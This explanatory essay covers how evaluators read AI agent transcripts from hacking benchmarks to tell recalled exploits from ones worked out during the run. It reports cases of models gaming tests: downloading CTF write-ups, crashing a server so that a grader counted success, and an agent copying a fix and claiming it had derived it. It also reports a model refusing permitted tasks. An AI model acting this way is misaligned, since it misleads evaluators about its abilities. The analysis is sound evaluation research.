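# Reading agent transcripts to tell recalled exploits from exploits worked out during the task

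## What an agent transcript records and why a correct answer is not enough

An agent transcript is the full record of one run of an AI agent on a task: its instructions, its written reasoning, the commands it issued and their outputs. Organisations that measure how well AI systems can hack run thousands of such tasks and usually publish only the share that each model solved, which doesn't show how it solved them. The agent may have studied the target and worked out an attack, or it may have remembered a solution published years earlier. An automatic grader scores both the same, so evaluators have to read the transcript to tell which happened.

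### The agent and its loop

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. An agent is a system that pursues a goal on its own, uses tools, and runs in a loop to decide what to do next. This definition comes from *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced models) and several other organisations. A tool is an outside function, such as a web browser or a program that executes code, and a tool call is the model's request to use one. A surrounding program, called the scaffold, passes the request to the tool and returns the result to the model. All of this normally runs in a sandbox, an environment cut off from systems the agent could damage.

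*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), a widely used set of 40 hacking tasks, describes the loop as three operations. At step *t* the model reads its memory *m<sub>t</sub>* and writes a response containing an action *a<sub>t</sub>*, typically a shell command. The framework executes *a<sub>t</sub>* and collects an observation *o<sub>t</sub>*, such as the contents of a file. It then adds the response and the observation to the memory, giving *m<sub>t+1</sub>*, and repeats the cycle until the agent submits an answer or runs out of steps. The memory can be much shorter than the transcript. The original Cybench agent kept only the opening prompt and its last three responses and observations, so someone reading step 40 of a transcript may know of an early clue that was no longer in the model's memory.

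### Two kinds of hacking task

A capture-the-flag task, or CTF, is a hacking exercise in which the goal is to find a secret string called the flag. In one Cybench task, MOTP, the agent gets the address of a website with a one-time-password login and a copy of the site's source files. The copy contains a dummy flag, and the real one is only on the live server. The files expose a username and password, and the code that checks the one-time password compares values so loosely that it accepts an input of the wrong type. Flaws like these are called vulnerabilities. An exploit is a procedure or program that uses a vulnerability to gain something the system should not allow, and the payload is the specific input it sends to the target. When the agent submits a string, the evaluator compares it with the real flag and awards 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

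Some CTFs have no live server. In Dynastic, the example that *Capture the Flags* (2026) takes from Cybench, the participant receives an encrypted message and the code that encrypted it, and has to reverse the encryption. A capable model could do that in its reasoning, without attacking anything, and still have solved the task as intended.

Many CTF challenges come from past competitions, and players like to publish write-ups of how they solved each one. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, notes that many Cybench tasks have write-ups online.

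The other common kind of task starts from a flaw in real software. In everyday use, "a CVE" is a publicly disclosed flaw that has a CVE ID, which the CVE Program's *Terminology* defines as a unique identifier for a specific vulnerability. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 tasks built from web application CVEs with severity scores of at least 9 out of 10. One task uses a WordPress site with Tutor LMS, a plugin for online courses. The plugin omits a permission check, so a visitor who has not logged in can add, change or delete data.

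The agent gets the site's address and a list of eight acceptable outcomes, including reading a secret database table, creating a file on the server and making the site unresponsive. In the "one-day" version it also gets the public description of the flaw, while in the "zero-day" version it has to find the flaw itself. A grading program on the target then checks whether any of the outcomes has occurred, for instance by using a checksum to see whether a database table's contents have changed.

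Here, "zero-day" means only that the prompt omits the vulnerability's description. Zhu and colleagues chose CVEs published between 1 May and 14 June 2024, and they based their reference exploits on published proofs of concept where these existed. A model trained since then may have read the same material and could recall it without being given the description.

### A short transcript, line by line

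The following run is invented, and it leaves the payload in general terms.

| Line | Kind of entry | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instruction | A photo gallery runs at a given address. Its source code is in a local folder. Find the flag, which has the form flag{…}. |
| 2 | Reasoning | The download page takes a file name from the visitor, so its code is the place to start. |
| 3 | Tool call | A shell command that prints the download page's source file. |
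| 4 | Tool output | The source code. The page adds whatever name the visitor sends to the path of the photo folder and checks nothing. |
| 5 | Reasoning | A name could point outside the photo folder. The flag may be in a neighbouring one. |
| 6 | Tool call | A Python script that asks the live site for a file outside the photo folder. |
| 7 | Tool output | An error: no such file. |
| 8 | Tool call | The same script with another location. |
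| 9 | Tool output | The text of a file, including a string in the flag's format. |
| 10 | Tool call | Submission of that string, which the grader accepts. |

Line 1 records the instruction the agent started with, which a reader needs to tell a discovery from a hint. If the instruction had described the flaw, the agent would get no credit for finding it in line 5. But a reader can't tell from the instruction whether the gallery was once a competition task with a dozen write-ups in the model's training data.

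The tool calls in lines 3, 6, 8 and 10 record exactly what the agent did, including the payload. They are much weaker evidence of where the idea came from. An agent that remembered this gallery could send the same request, and it might well print the source file first as a routine step.

Outputs are the most reliable part of the record because the target or the sandbox produces them, not the model. Lines 8 and 9 together establish that the string came back from the live site in response to a specific request. But a script prints whatever its author put into it, so a flag that appears in an output may already have been in the script the model wrote one line earlier. The reader therefore has to check the call before trusting the result.

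Only lines 2 and 5 contain a reason. Readers can verify that line 5 follows from line 4. They can't verify from the transcript alone that line 5 is why the agent sent the request in line 6, because a model that had recognised the task could have written the same sentence.

### When the reasoning is missing

Many evaluators never get lines 2 and 5 in full. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, no setting returns the raw reasoning. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, but recent models such as Claude Fable 5.2 return no reasoning text by default. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning, according to its *Reasoning models*, but provides a summary on request and reports how many tokens (the small units of text a model reads and writes) the reasoning used. The summaries described in Google's *Gemini thinking* are likewise condensed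 versions of the model's raw thoughts.

A summary of the model's reasoning may be missing what an evaluator most wants to see. According to Anthropic's guide, its summaries keep the key ideas, but a summariser could reasonably leave out a passing remark that the task looks familiar, and that remark might be the most useful evidence. A token count is even less useful because it shows only that the model reasoned at some length.

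Sometimes a transcript has no reasoning because the model wrote none. Claude models can skip the reasoning step when a request seems simple. In Anthropic's format, reasoning that the model produced but the response omits leaves an empty block, while skipped reasoning leaves no block, so an evaluator who keeps the raw responses can tell the two apart. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes both kinds of gap. Its team lacked full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the specific action the team was studying. The team did have raw reasoning from GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos Preview, so how much of a run an evaluator can read depends on the model and on the access its developer grants.

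### What pass rates left out of 6,390 runs

The best-known demonstration that scores need checking against transcripts is a case study from October 2025. The UK AI Security Institute ran nine models ten times on each of 71 private CTFs, producing 6,390 transcripts. The models dated from February 2024 to May 2025 and came from two developers, which the study calls A and B. Each agent had a shell, a Python tool, two tools for taking compiled programs apart and a tool for submitting flags, which it could use any number of times. A run ended when the agent submitted the right flag, overflowed the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) or used 2.5 million tokens.

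By the usual measure, the share of tasks a model solves at least once in ten attempts, newer models did better, and the newest from each developer solved 55% of the tasks. But in the transcripts, about 30% of the runs by one model, B4, were some 800 messages long, and 95% of its messages in those runs were variants of an apology for not being able to comply. B4 entered most of these apologies into the flag-submission tool, which it called 60,000 times over 710 attempts. Its score was therefore a poor measure of its skill on nearly a third of the tasks, because it had not tried them.

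Other models gave up more gradually. On ten tasks that no model solved, three of developer B's models declared the task unsolvable, asked for more information or gave instructions to the user in 20 to 60% of their messages. The same three models made a tool call in fewer than three quarters of their messages, although the scaffold expected one in every message. Two of developer A's reasoning models hardly used their reasoning mode, even though the researchers had set it to "high". The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a shorter companion piece, concludes more generally that a pass rate measures how often a model fails but not why, and that a refusal or a software bug can look like a lack of ability.

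Nearly all of these problems make a score too low. The researchers began by reading failed runs and looked much less closely at how the other runs succeeded. They checked for runs with fewer than two messages from the model, which would have suggested a lucky guess or a broken grader, and found none. That is a weak test for memory, since an agent that has memorized an answer can still run a few commands before submitting it. Their scanner, a language model that searched the transcripts for predefined statements, read the agents' commentary but not their reasoning or tool calls. Because the tasks were private, the agents were unlikely to have memorized the flags, but most published benchmarks lack that protection.

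Scores can also be too high. When CAISI searched its own logs, it found that GPT-5 and an older OpenAI model, o3, had downloaded write-ups of Cybench tasks and submitted the answers. On CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, GPT-4o was supposed to use a particular CVE to send a server into an endless loop. Instead, it sent the server an endless stream of random data, the server stopped responding, and the grader recorded a success. Reported scores on CVE-Bench have risen sharply. The best agent that Zhu and colleagues tested in 2025 exploited 13% of the flaws, and by February 2026 OpenAI was reporting 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex. *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists the 90% figure alongside earlier results. Loopholes alone are unlikely to explain such a large increase, but the 90% comes from the first version of the benchmark, whose grading later auditors found faulty, and the percentage doesn't show how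 many of those successes used the intended flaw.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller et al., 2026) counts captured flags separately from successful exploits. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent receives an input that triggers a known flaw in real software and must build a full exploit from it. To succeed, the agent must capture the flag, and a second agent that reads the transcript must judge that the exploit used the intended flaw. Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 flags and passed the second check on 157 of them. GPT-5.5 captured 210 and passed on 120.

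Weakness is only one possible cause of the shortfall. Wang and colleagues read the runs and found that agents had often come across a more powerful flaw near the intended one, and had occasionally looked for entirely new ones, which is arguably more impressive. They also note that agents may already know of flaws in old software versions. Finding a different flaw during the run and recalling a known one would both produce the same gap between the two counts.

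*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,435 runs by six recent models on four sets of CTFs. The transcripts contained a demonstrated attack for 62 to 87% of the recovered flags, depending on the set.

Each route to the flag supports a different claim about what the model would do on a new target, so it matters which route the agent took and how sure a reader of the transcript can be about it. If the agent worked out the attack from what it saw of the target, there is reason to expect it to exploit a comparable flaw that nobody has written about. If it remembered the exploit for this target, the result supports only the narrower claim that the model can attack systems whose weaknesses were public before its training ended, which is still worrying for anybody running old software. Remembering a general method and adapting it to unfamiliar code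 falls between these two cases. An agent that found a write-up during the run has shown that it can search, which helps only where a solution exists and the agent can reach it. If the agent found the flag in a readable file, the result mostly reflects how the task was set up, and a lucky guess isn't evidence of any ability.

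## What counts as recalling an exploit and what counts as building one

Recall means producing a flag, an exploit or a technique from what the model learned in training, while construction means working out an exploit from observations of the target during the run. Most successful runs involve both. To break into a web application, for example, an agent needs to know which page has the flaw, what kind of attack works on it, and details such as the names of database tables, and each of these may come from either source. A usable definition therefore has to specify the source of each piece of the attack.

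### The categories and their neighbours

| Category | What happens | How it differs from its nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of the flag | The model produces the secret string itself from training. | If the model calculates the string from material in the task, as in a decryption exercise, that is construction. |
| Recall of a complete exploit | The model produces a working attack on this particular flaw from training, including the details specific to the target. | In technique-level recall, the agent has to get those details from the target. |
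| Technique-level recall | The model remembers a general method of attack, and the agent fits it to a new target. | The method would suit many programs. A remembered exploit suits one program, or a few versions of it. |
| Adaptation of a remembered exploit | The agent starts from a remembered exploit for this flaw and changes it because of something it observed. | Filling in the target's address isn't adaptation, since it requires no understanding of the flaw. |
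| Construction | The agent works out the attack from the target, apart from anything the instructions supplied. | The agent may use remembered techniques, but it doesn't start from a remembered exploit for this flaw. |
| Lookup | The agent gets a solution during the run from an outside source, such as a web page. | The transcript contains the search or download. Recall involves no such step. |
| Exposed answer | The agent comes across the flag or a finished solution inside its own working environment. | The answer was already in the sandbox, so the agent needed neither an outside source nor an attack. |
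| Guess | The agent tries a value that neither memory nor observation favoured, and it works. | Trying a product's well-known default password is recall, even if the agent calls it a guess. |

Milner and colleagues use similar labels, but theirs describe where the flag came from, not where the idea for the attack came from.

Evaluators can test for recall of the flag directly. In *Reveree*, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave models only the descriptions of reverse-engineering challenges, in which an agent has to recover how a compiled program works, and asked for the flags. The models reproduced flags from picoCTF, a large public competition, but showed very little recall of flags from another collection, NYU-CTF. When the team renamed or reworded challenges, the agents still solved most of the ones they had solved before. So a model that can recite a flag beforehand may still have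 analysed the program in a given run. Showing that it recalled the flag in that run takes other evidence.

Technique-level recall needs its own category because a model can know a method without being able to use it. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) tests technical knowledge with single-choice and open-ended questions meant to isolate it from reasoning ability. A model could do well on these questions and still fail to notice the line in an unfamiliar program where the method applies.

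An agent that copies an answer it found can appear to have built it if the reader trusts the agent's own account. *Recall, not reasoning*, a study by the software security company Endor Labs of agents that repair vulnerable code, describes an agent that found a copy of the corrected code in .tox, a folder created by a Python testing tool. The agent copied the fix character for character, including a comment, and claimed to have worked it out independently. But the earlier part of the transcript contained no draft or hypothesis that the copy could have confirmed. Endor Labs distinguishes this kind of copying from fetching a patch from the web, from searching the project's version history and from remembering the fix. It also points out that using remembered knowledge isn't necessarily wrong in ordinary software work, and the same is true of hacking tasks.

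### One task, three successful runs

Suppose an invented recipe site called Larder has public source code and a published flaw. Its search page pastes the visitor's search term straight into a database query, so a visitor can add instructions that read private data. This attack is called SQL injection. In a common form of it, the added instruction must return as many columns as the original query. The target runs version 3 of Larder, whose query returns five columns, and the flag is in a table of administrator notes. Three agents get the site's address and source code, and all three submit the right flag.

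In the replay run, the agent's first request contains the payload published for version 3, and the response includes the flag. The whole run counts as recall of a complete exploit.

In the repair run, the agent sends a payload it remembers from a write-up about version 2, whose query returned four columns. The database returns a column-count mismatch error. The agent opens the search page's source code, counts five columns, adds one to the payload and gets the flag. The label for this run is adaptation of a remembered exploit.

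The source-reading run is labeled construction. The agent opens the search page's code and notices that the search term goes into the query unchecked. It then reads the file that defines the database, finds the table of administrator notes, counts the columns and writes a payload that works.

Labelling the steps separately gives a different picture.

| Step | Replay run | Repair run | Source-reading run |
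|---|---|---|---|
| Locating the flaw | Exploit recall | Exploit recall | Construction, from the source code |
| Choosing the method | Exploit recall | Exploit recall | Technique-level recall |
| Finding the right table | Exploit recall | Exploit recall | Construction, from the database definition |
| Matching the columns | Exploit recall | Exploit recall, then construction after the error | Construction, from the source code |

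Only the replay run's label fits every step. In the repair run, labelled "adaptation", the agent worked out one correction and recalled everything else. That correction is good evidence that it can diagnose an error and fix an exploit, but the run provides no evidence that it could have found the flaw. In the source-reading run, labelled "construction", the agent did find the flaw, but it recognised the danger only because it had learned about SQL injection in training. It also never had to recover from a failure, so the repair run is more informative about whether an agent can fix a broken exploit.

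If half of a model's successes carry the label "construction", a reader might assume that the model found the flaw by itself in those tasks, but the instructions may have described the flaw in some of them. An evaluator should count the labels for locating the flaw to learn whether a model can find flaws in new code, and look at the later steps to learn whether a small change to the software would stop the model.

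Benkraouda and colleagues divide reverse-engineering runs into eight stages, from identifying the file type to producing the flag. They separate recognising an algorithm from naming it, so an agent gets credit for recognising what a loop does to its data even if it doesn't know the textbook term. Their stages record how far the agent got. An evaluator could also record where the idea at each stage came from, which would produce something like the table above for a real run.

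That table is much harder to fill in for a real run, because the reader has to infer where each idea came from instead of being told, as in the Larder example. For some steps, the right label will be "unknown".

### A plan that experts had rejected

The definitions face a harder test in a benchmark built from real software. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, collected 41 patched flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. For each flaw, the agent gets the vulnerable source code, a short description and the patch that fixed it, but no working exploit. A grading program checks for 16 capabilities, which range from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. In between, the agent has to build what exploit developers call primitives, reusable operations such as reading a chosen location in memory. It also has to get past the V8 sandbox, a barrier meant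 to confine the damage from a flaw to one region of memory. (This is a defence inside V8, separate from the sandbox that contains the agent.)

CVE-2023-6702, one of the 41 flaws, had a public exploit well before the benchmark existed. Haein Lee and Yun (2024) described their exploit at a security conference in *From the Vulnerability to the Victory*. (Seunghyun Lee, who co-wrote ExploitBench, is a different person.) Claude Mythos Preview also gained full control of V8 through this flaw, but by a different method.

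*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, a post by Anthropic researchers (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), includes Seunghyun Lee's account of the run. Lee had privately discussed exactly this plan with the earlier exploit's author, and the two had quickly dismissed it as too complex. According to Lee, Mythos Preview carried it out "without any publicly available information on this specific exploit technique". Cheng and colleagues add that its exploit worked almost every time, whereas they describe the public ones as probabilistic and uncontrolled. The difference may be smaller than that suggests, because Haein Lee and Yun had entered their exploit in v8CTF, Google's reward programme for V8 exploits, which according to their slides required a success rate of more than 80%.

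Lookup is easy to rule out because Lee and Brumley run the agents in containers with no internet access. The agents probably didn't recall a complete exploit either, since the public exploits worked differently. That conclusion depends on Seunghyun Lee being right that nobody had published the plan. Lee is well placed to judge, having ranked first among researchers in Chrome's vulnerability reward programme in 2024 and 2025, but no one can know everything in a model's training data.

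Adaptation is harder to exclude, at least for the opening of the attack. The model may have recalled how to trigger the flaw from the 2024 exploit, then built the rest of the attack itself. Or it may have learned how to trigger the flaw from the task, because Lee and Brumley left each patch intact, and many patches include a test that triggers the flaw. A step copied from such a test would be neither recalled nor built, since the evaluator supplied it.

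The later steps probably involved technique-level recall. Exploit developers have standard primitives for V8, such as finding the memory address of an object or making the engine treat chosen data as an object, and the benchmark's instructions list the ones it checks. The model seems to have constructed the plan that connected these primitives and the details that made it work. If the whole run needs a single label, "construction" fits best, with the origin of the trigger marked as unknown.

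This case, unlike the Larder example, shows that an agent can construct an exploit from familiar parts and a plan that others have already thought of. Construction requires that the agent didn't get the combination from a source and had to fit it to the target. Lee and the other expert had thought of this plan but rejected it because it was hard to execute, so much of the credit belongs to the execution. Lee called the execution flawless, although that can't be equally true of every attempt. On the benchmark's website, Mythos Preview averages 12 of the 16 capabilities over three ordinary runs on this flaw, and 8 over three runs with automatic reminders to keep working.

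### What Lee and Brumley saw in the other runs

Lee and Brumley observe that agents recall techniques, much as human exploit researchers do. The agents used patterns typical of a class of flaws and familiar ways of building primitives. In the reliable runs that produced primitives inside the V8 sandbox, the agents read the patch, identified the data type or assumption it affected, and built primitives around that. On their website, Lee and Brumley report that they haven't seen an agent reproduce a known exploit line by line.

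Seunghyun Lee also read through the Mythos Preview transcripts to check that the results were legitimate. In an announcement reproduced in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-41417* (2026), Lee describes the model reasoning through flaws, testing hypotheses, debugging and writing helper scripts at about the level of a fairly competent browser security researcher.

This expert testimony deserves weight, but it supports a narrower claim than "the agents did not remember the exploits". None of the benchmark's eleven automated checks compares a submission with published exploits, so the observation depends on people noticing a resemblance. The grader changes the memory layout between rounds, which defeats a copied exploit with fixed addresses, and Lee and Brumley note that a word-for-word copy would have the wrong form for their grader. Both points rule out verbatim copying. An agent could still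 remember a published exploit in full and rework it to suit the grader, which would be adaptation, possibly with only small changes. Lee and Brumley don't claim to have proved that no run involved memorization.

An opening message printed in the paper's appendix tells the agent that it has no prior knowledge of any vulnerability and must ignore anything it thinks it knows about a CVE. This can't make a model forget an exploit, but it might stop the model from mentioning that it recognises one. The absence of remarks such as "I know this bug" is therefore weak evidence that the model worked out the exploit during the task. The website describes a shorter opening message, so it isn't clear which runs included the instruction.

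Flaws with no public exploit provide a clearer test. Bugcrowd, the security company where Brumley is chief AI and science officer, cites CVE-2024-0519 as evidence that Mythos Preview isn't just memorizing. Attackers had used this flaw before the patch, but there was no public report or working demonstration of it. According to Lee's announcement, researchers had tried for a year to reproduce it and failed. Mythos Preview is therefore very unlikely to have recalled a complete exploit.

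However, the model made much less progress on CVE-2024-0519. Its average score on the website is 4 of the 16 capabilities with reminders and 2 without, and a score of 2 requires only reaching the patched code. CVE-2024-0519 is therefore better evidence against recall than CVE-2023-6702, but it supports the claim that the model can work out how to trigger an undocumented flaw more firmly than the claim that it can build a complete exploit for one.

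### Whether recall and construction form a continuum

If agents nearly always build with remembered techniques, one might doubt that recall and construction are separate things at all. The argument can be put like this:

1. Every constructed exploit relies on techniques that the model learned beforehand.
2. A remembered exploit and a remembered technique differ only in how much detail about the target they contain. Between the two extremes are exploits for an earlier version, exploits for a similar product and templates for a whole class of flaws.
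3. Each move along this series leaves the agent a little more to work out from the target, and no single move turns recall into something else.
4. So recall and construction are the two ends of one scale, and any boundary between them is a convention.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute. It's true of the source-reading agent in the Larder example and of human researchers, and Lee and Brumley's observation supports it for the agents they tested. Premise 2 is plausible for payloads. In the repair run, the remembered payload was wrong by one column. If it had also been wrong about the table and the page, the agent would have had little left except the general idea of SQL injection, and it would be arbitrary to pick the exact correction at which the agent stopped adapting the old payload and started building a new one.

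I find premise 3 less convincing for the step of locating the flaw.

Unless an agent remembers an account of this particular flaw, and so knows where to look, it has to find the flaw among thousands of lines of code, which is a different job from filling in missing details. An agent can also have a partial memory here, such as a vague association between a product and a class of flaw, but the gap between having some account of the flaw and having none is wider than the gaps between neighbouring payloads.

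The premises also don't support a single scale, because it would have to rank all runs. The repair agent remembered where the flaw was and worked out a correction, while the source-reading agent worked out where the flaw was and never had to correct anything, so neither is simply further along than the other. If there is a continuum, there is one for each step, which is another reason to label steps separately.

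The main reply to the argument is that, although the boundary is blurred, the distinction still helps predict success on unseen targets, where the agent has no remembered details to use.

The three runs support different predictions about how the agent would do in other cases. If Larder's developers rename the table of administrator notes, the published payload stops working. The replay run gives no reason to expect the agent to recover, the repair run gives some, and the source-reading agent would read the new name in the source. If another team makes the same mistake in a new program with no write-up, only the source-reading run suggests that the agent would find it. If a flaw requires a technique that doesn't appear in the training data, all three runs give little evidence of how the agent would do.

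Agents still solved most of the same challenges after the surface changes in *Reveree*, which suggests that they weren't just reciting flags tied to a familiar name or description. But renaming or rewording a challenge leaves the program's logic intact, so a model could still recognise the program and remember how to solve it. The test is therefore better at detecting recall of a flag than recall of a complete exploit.

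ExploitBench has a similar limit, which Lee and Brumley state on their website. All the vulnerabilities it uses are public, so its scores measure what a model can do with public material available, not how well it would generalise to unseen ones. At most, the CVE-2023-6702 run supports a prediction about building an exploit once somebody has identified the flaw. The agent had the patch from the start, so the run is no evidence that it could have found the flaw on its own.

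## Getting it right the first time as a sign of recall

An agent that works out an exploit by studying the target usually makes mistakes before it succeeds, so when an attack works immediately, evaluators suspect that the model had seen it before. First-attempt correctness means the first complete exploit the agent sends to the target succeeds. Requests that only probe the target, for instance to provoke an error message, don't count as attempts. The strength of this signal depends on how often the same model would succeed on its first attempt without recall, and that rate has probably risen a great deal.

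### Four meanings of "first time"

| Measure | What has to go right | What may have gone wrong before that |
|---|---|---|
| Correct first command | The agent's opening command does what the agent intended. | Nothing |
| Correct first exploit (first-attempt correctness) | The first attack on the target works. | Failed commands and failed tests away from the target |
| Correct first flag submission | The grader accepts the first string the agent submits. | Any number of failed exploits |
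| Pass@1 | A single run ends in success. | All of the above, and in some set-ups wrong flags too |

The invented photo gallery run lacks first-attempt correctness because the first exploit failed when the agent asked for a file that didn't exist. This is true even though the first command printed the source file as intended, the first flag submitted was correct, and the run would count as a success under pass@1.

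Pass@1 causes the most confusion because developers usually publish it. An evaluator runs the agent *n* times on each task, counts the *c* runs that succeed, and averages *c*/*n* over all the tasks. The "1" refers to one run, however long it lasts. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on ExploitBench, a "single uninterrupted attempt" could last 300 turns. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compares about fifteen hacking benchmarks. It includes pass@1 scores from runs of up to 100 million tokens, as well as OpenAI's CTF results, which use pass@12, the chance that at least one of twelve runs succeeds.

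An agent can submit wrong flags and still succeed. In the basic agent that *CyberEvolver* starts from, a rejected flag only adds a message to the agent's history, and the run continues. None of these scores records whether the first exploit worked, so an evaluator has to check the transcript.

### Where the details came from

Immediate success suggests memory mainly because of what a working exploit contains. The inference goes like this:

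1. The first exploit contained a detail specific to the target, such as the name of a database table.
2. Nothing the agent had seen by then contained that detail or allowed the agent to calculate it.
3. The detail was too arbitrary to guess.
4. So the model probably knew it before the run.

To check premise 2, a reader has to search everything in the model's context, including material that the scaffold loaded. For example, CyberEvolver, a system from Fudan University, rewrites the agent's prompts and playbooks for a particular target after each failed run, then tries again. On one CTF challenge that about 4% of 1,096 competing teams had solved, the original agent used up its budget trying to forge a cookie, while a later version solved the task in 18 steps. Someone who read those 18 steps without the rewritten instructions could mistake lessons from the earlier failures for knowledge the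 model recalled from training.

Premise 3 fails when there are few plausible answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes this problem for agents that try to explain the inner workings of neural networks. With a small set of hypotheses, an agent can guess accurately without running any experiments. A hacking agent that looks for the flag in a file called flag.txt, or for passwords in a table called users, can guess correctly in much the same way.

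Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBAIT*, applied a version of this inference to 72 runs in which agents rebuilt published biology software. The agents had no internet access and received either the abstract or the full text of the paper describing the software. A language model searched the transcripts for remembered details that the supplied material didn't contain. It found clear evidence of recall in 7 runs and suggestive evidence in 17 more. Of these 24 runs, 17 involved ProteinMPNN, the oldest and most widely copied of the three tools, as one would expect if the agents were remembering it. A separate comparison with ProteinMPNN's original code found the most overlap, 6.3% on average, in runs where Claude Opus 5 had seen only the abstract.

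However, the judge flagged 14 of the 36 runs with the full paper and 10 of the 36 with the abstract. One would expect the reverse, because the paper supplies details that an agent would otherwise have to remember. Muthupandiyan and colleagues note that the pattern is consistent with agents drawing on the paper, in which case the judge sometimes mistook details the agent had read there for details it had recalled. The difference is only four runs and could be chance, but a human reading a long transcript could easily make the same mistake.

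### The inference in numbers

Bayes' rule gives the probability of recall after a first-attempt success. Let *R* mean that the model recalled a complete exploit, *C* that the agent constructed one, and *F* that the first exploit worked. Suppose the evaluator has already ruled out lookup, exposed answers and guesses, so that *R* and *C* are the only possibilities. Then

P(*R* | *F*) = P(*F* | *R*) P(*R*) / [P(*F* | *R*) P(*R*) + P(*F* | *C*) P(*C*)].

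The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Suppose an evaluator puts the chance of recall at 20% before looking at the first exploit, and that recalled exploits work the first time in 70% of cases and constructed ones in 10%. Out of 1,000 such runs, 200 would involve recall, and 140 of those would succeed at once. Of the other 800 runs, 80 would succeed at once. Recall would therefore account for 140 of the 220 immediate successes, or 64%.

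Now suppose a stronger model constructs a correct exploit the first time in 50% of cases. The 800 constructed runs then produce 400 immediate successes, and recall accounts for 140 of the 540 in total, or 26%. The same observation now raises the evaluator's initial estimate of 20% only slightly.

| Constructed exploits that work first time | Chance of recall if the first exploit works | Chance of recall if it fails |
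|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 8% |
| 50% | 26% | 13% |
| 70% | 20% | 20% |
| 90% | 16% | 43% |

If exploits constructed during the task work on the first try 70% of the time, they succeed as often as recalled ones, so first-try success no longer helps tell them apart. Above 70%, a failed first exploit is stronger evidence of recall than a successful one. A very capable agent that reads the target carefully will rarely get the details wrong, whereas a remembered exploit may have been written for another version. This reversal assumes that recalled exploits still work only 70% of the time, but a stronger model might raise that rate by checking a remembered exploit against the target before sending it.

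The starting probability also matters. If the task is private and the evaluator puts the chance of recall at 2%, an immediate success raises it only to 12.5%, even with the weaker model.

Repeating the run adds limited evidence of recall because the runs share a task. With the stronger model, an immediate success is 1.4 times as likely under recall as under construction. If the runs were independent, ten immediate successes would multiply the odds of recall by 1.4 ten times, bringing its probability to 88%. But if the 50% figure means that half of all tasks are easy enough for the model to get right every time, ten immediate successes on one task are hardly more informative than one.

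### How the CyberEvolver team audited its runs

In *CyberEvolver*, the Fudan team audited its successful runs because it worried that published solutions might explain some of the results. For NYU-CTF and AutoPenBench, two benchmarks in which the agent has to submit a flag, the team looked for two warning signs: a flag submitted before any meaningful interaction with the target, and a flag with no support in the earlier outputs. It reports that the successful runs generally showed neither sign, and that the agents usually spent several steps inspecting the target, running tools and revising their approach before submitting a flag.

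The team also used token counts to check for recall. Even runs of ACE, a method it tested for comparison, typically took hundreds of thousands of tokens, far more than an agent needs to submit a remembered flag.

CVE-Bench tasks have no flag to memorize, so the team instead looked for work specific to the target, such as inspecting the service and adjusting the exploit in response to errors, and generally found it. The team conceded that the models might have seen published solutions, security advisories or exploit outlines before the run, but thought memorized answers were unlikely to be the main reason for the gains.

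That conclusion is plausible for remembered flags, which the two warning signs are designed to catch. The signs are much less likely to catch a remembered exploit, because an agent that looks around the target out of habit and then sends a published payload has still interacted with the target, and the flag still appears in the output. The team also doesn't report how many runs it audited or how many showed either sign, so "generally" could allow for a fair number of exceptions.

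The token argument is weaker still, because the published averages combine solved and unsolved runs. With DeepSeek-V3.1, ACE solved 47 of 192 NYU-CTF challenges and averaged about 492,000 tokens per run. If the 47 successful runs had used only 5,000 tokens each, the other 145 would have needed to average about 650,000. That is plausible, since ACE averaged more than that with each of the other three models. Agents also reread their growing history at every step, so a large total can come from a modest amount of work.

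The second warning sign, an unsupported flag, can also raise false alarms. Milner and colleagues had people examine all 127 runs in which the flag first appeared in the model's reasoning rather than in any output. The model had worked out the flag in 115 of them and recalled it in only 9 (7%). They also found that simple automatic detectors do poorly. An unsupported flag is still a good reason to read the run closely.

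### When a constructed exploit works at once

Some tasks are so easy that a competent agent is unlikely to fail, as when the source code contains one obvious flaw and the location of the secret. Milner and colleagues found that runs on InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 introductory challenges, used a median of 2.5 distinct techniques, compared with 9 on Cybench. One would expect even a model that had never seen an InterCode-CTF challenge to solve it immediately.

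On harder tasks, the agent may have failed somewhere other than on the target. CTF players often get a copy of the vulnerable program, and an agent can attack the copy until its exploit works before it sends anything to the live server. In *CTFusion* (2026), a benchmark that uses live competitions, agents download the challenge files, solve the task locally and then submit a flag. The first submission may be correct after an hour of errors. The transcript includes those errors, but an evaluator who reads only the traffic to the target, or only the submissions, will miss them.

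Drafts inside the model's reasoning are harder to check. A model can write a payload, count the columns, notice that it has one too few and correct it, all before its first command. If the developer withholds the reasoning, the evaluator sees only the corrected version. Some tools also let a model reason between actions. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview one such tool, called "think", for its hacking evaluations.

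Even without hidden drafts, an agent has usually observed a lot before its first exploit. In the runs that Milner and colleagues studied, 52% of the agents' steps were reconnaissance, 19% were vulnerability analysis and only 15% were exploitation. Whether a correct first exploit suggests recall depends on whether those earlier steps supplied its details.

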